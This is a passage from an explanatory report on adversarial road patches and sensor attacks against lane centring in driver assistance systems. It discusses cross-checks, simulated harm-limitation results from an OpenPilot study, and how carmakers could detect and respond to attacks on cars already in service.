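Defences without a guarantee need tests against adaptive attackers, who know about the defence and design around it. Saxena and colleagues write that such attackers routinely break these defences. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a survey of 237 papers by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, reaches a similar judgement about image filters. It also finds that researchers test most defences in a narrow range of physical conditions and rarely extend the protection to planning or control.

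In the lidar experiments described earlier, pulse fingerprinting largely withstood the ordinary removal attack but not the version designed to evade it. A carmaker that had tested only the ordinary attack would have measured accurately but wrongly concluded that fingerprinting protects against removal attacks.

### Cross-checks when one source is deceived

A second source is useful only if the attack does not affect it too. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested this by running a recent version of OpenPilot in simulation and imitating a patch on the back of the car ahead that makes the car seem further away. Automatic emergency braking prevented every accident when it had its own unaffected sensor, but only 19% of them when it used the same false distance as the rest of the system.

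Attackers may also be able to deceive two different sensors at once. Gupta and Passerone describe 3D-printed objects that Cao and colleagues designed in 2021 to fool cameras and lidars together. They also describe a shape by Wei and colleagues that hides a person from both visible-light and infrared detectors. The frustum attack keeps false lidar points consistent with the camera image. Its designers tested it on five models with three types of camera-lidar fusion, and it worked against more than one type.

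These attacks rule out the assumption that a second sensor is sufficient simply because it works differently. They target object detection, however, so they do not show that anyone can fool two independent lane detectors. For lane centring, a lidar could detect markings by the difference in reflection between paint and asphalt. The carmaker would then need to test patches that include reflective material, and many cars with lane centring have no lidar.

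A stored map is another possible check, since a sheet on the road cannot change it. But the car has to know its position accurately to compare the map with the lanes it detects, and small errors in positioning or lane detection can look like an attack. The map may also be out of date after roadworks.

A map that the car builds from its own sensors as it drives is less independent. If the lane detector and the map use the same camera images, agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduces a low-cost attack on maps built this way, using subtle roadside interference.

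Old images of the same place could also help. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues report that a system by Etim and Szefer compares camera images with historical ones and was 100% effective against recent attacks on traffic signs. Signs rarely change, so an alteration is easy to spot. The comparison may work less well against the road patch, because it imitates a repair and every repair changes the road surface.

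Whatever the source, false alarms will greatly outnumber real ones. Suppose a car meets a patch once every 100 million kilometres and the check raises a false alarm once every 1,000 kilometres. There would be 100,000 false alarms for every patch. The car's reaction to an alarm therefore has to be safe when nothing is wrong, which rules out an emergency stop in fast traffic.

Detecting the deception also does not give the car the correct lane. If the car hands control to a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react, it will travel about 50 metres in that time at 45 mph. For that distance it needs a path that does not come from the false lane, such as one from a stored map or the last one it computed before the check failed. An engineer who counts an error as corrected when the alarm sounds would underestimate P(uncorrected | fooled).

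### What drivers and emergency braking can prevent

Chen and colleagues also simulated attacks on lane centring, which makes their study a rare source of numbers for the harm-limitation goal. The simulated car travelled at 50 mph behind another vehicle in six traffic situations. The researchers added errors of the size reported for earlier patches directly to OpenPilot's planned path instead of showing the car a patch, so the simulations start after perception has already failed.

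Without protection, the car left its lane in every run. The table shows how often different protections prevented that or any other accident. Most of them were tested in 120 runs.

| Protection | Accidents prevented |
|---|---|
| Driver alone, reacting in 1.0 second | 77.5% |
| Driver alone, reacting in 2.5 seconds | 48.3% |
| Driver alone, reacting in 3.5 seconds | 40.0% |
| Emergency braking alone, with its own sensor | 40.8% |
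| Driver reacting in 2.5 seconds, limits on commands, and emergency braking with its own sensor | 53.3% |
| Machine-learning controller with trustworthy sensor data | 40.0% |

An alert driver clearly helps, but the average driver still fails about half the time. Differences of a few points mean little with so few runs. For example, a driver who reacted in 3.0 seconds did slightly better than one who reacted in 2.5 seconds.

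Emergency braking helped because the car accelerated towards the vehicle in front, which triggered the brakes before the car left its lane. Every situation in the study included a vehicle ahead, so the benefit may not apply elsewhere. With no vehicle ahead, nothing would trigger the brakes until the car was already heading for a barrier or an oncoming truck.

The simulated driver may also have had an advantage over a real one. The model assumes that the driver responds when the car issues a lane departure warning or comes within half a metre of a line. The simulated attack altered only the desired path and left the detected lines intact, so both cues still worked. A real patch bends the detected lines and can keep the warning silent, as in the Camry test. The driver could then notice the drift only by watching the road.

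Weather also affects how many accidents the car avoids. With a driver, limits on commands, and emergency braking that used the deceived camera, it avoided 47% of accidents on a dry road and 18% on a simulated icy road. An attacker can wait for ice, so the carmaker should use the figure for the worst conditions in which lane centring remains available.

Engineers also cannot assume that each added protection helps, so a carmaker has to test the complete combination it sells. When the researchers attacked distance and steering together, a driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but a driver combined with emergency braking and limits on commands prevented only 50% to 52%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to emergency braking, which overrode the driver. But their figures fit that explanation poorly, because the driver and command limits prevented only 38% without emergency braking.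 The limits may have blocked some of the driver's corrections.

If every lane departure led to harm, the result for the average driver would imply a P(harm | uncorrected) of about 0.52, close to the 0.50 in the illustrative calculation. The true value could be lower because many departures end without a collision, or higher because the simulation's assumptions favored the driver. Tests with real drivers on a closed track, using warnings that depend on the camera under attack, would be much better evidence.

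### Finding new attacks in service

None of the defence studies discussed above measures how quickly a carmaker would recognize an attack on cars already on the road. Regulation 155 requires carmakers to monitor attacks and report on them, but having a monitoring process does not show that the process works. The response goal therefore needs its own measurement.

A useful quantity is the chance *d* that the carmaker recognizes a patch after one car has met it. If encounters are independent, the chance that it has still noticed nothing after *n* of them is

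(1 − *d*)^*n*

With an illustrative *d* of 5%, the carmaker would need 59 encounters to have a 95% chance of noticing. On average, it would notice after 20. If the probability of harm is 0.24 per encounter, as in the worse column of the earlier example, those 20 encounters would cause about five crashes. Raising *d* to 50% would reduce the average to two encounters and the expected number of crashes to about 0.5. Monitoring can therefore reduce harm considerably even if it does not protect the first victim.

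A carmaker can estimate *d* without waiting for an attacker. It could drive over patches on a closed track, mix the recordings with ordinary data from customers' cars, and count how many of the patches its analysts find without being told where to look. The recordings would need to include camera images and the detected lane. Cars cannot upload everything they see, partly for privacy reasons, so the exercise should select data by the same rules as the real service.

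Analysts also need to compare cars. One unexplained swerve could have many causes, but several cars of the same model that swerve at the same place on the same day probably share a cause. It may be a badly sealed crack, in which case the safety team has found a new triggering condition.

The carmaker should measure how long it takes to remedy an attack as well as how long it takes to recognise one. Retraining a lane detector could take months, and the new version would need the full set of patch tests again. In the meantime, the carmaker could switch off lane centring near the affected location and ask the road authority to inspect the surface. These steps would protect drivers from the patch at that location, but not from a copy laid elsewhere.
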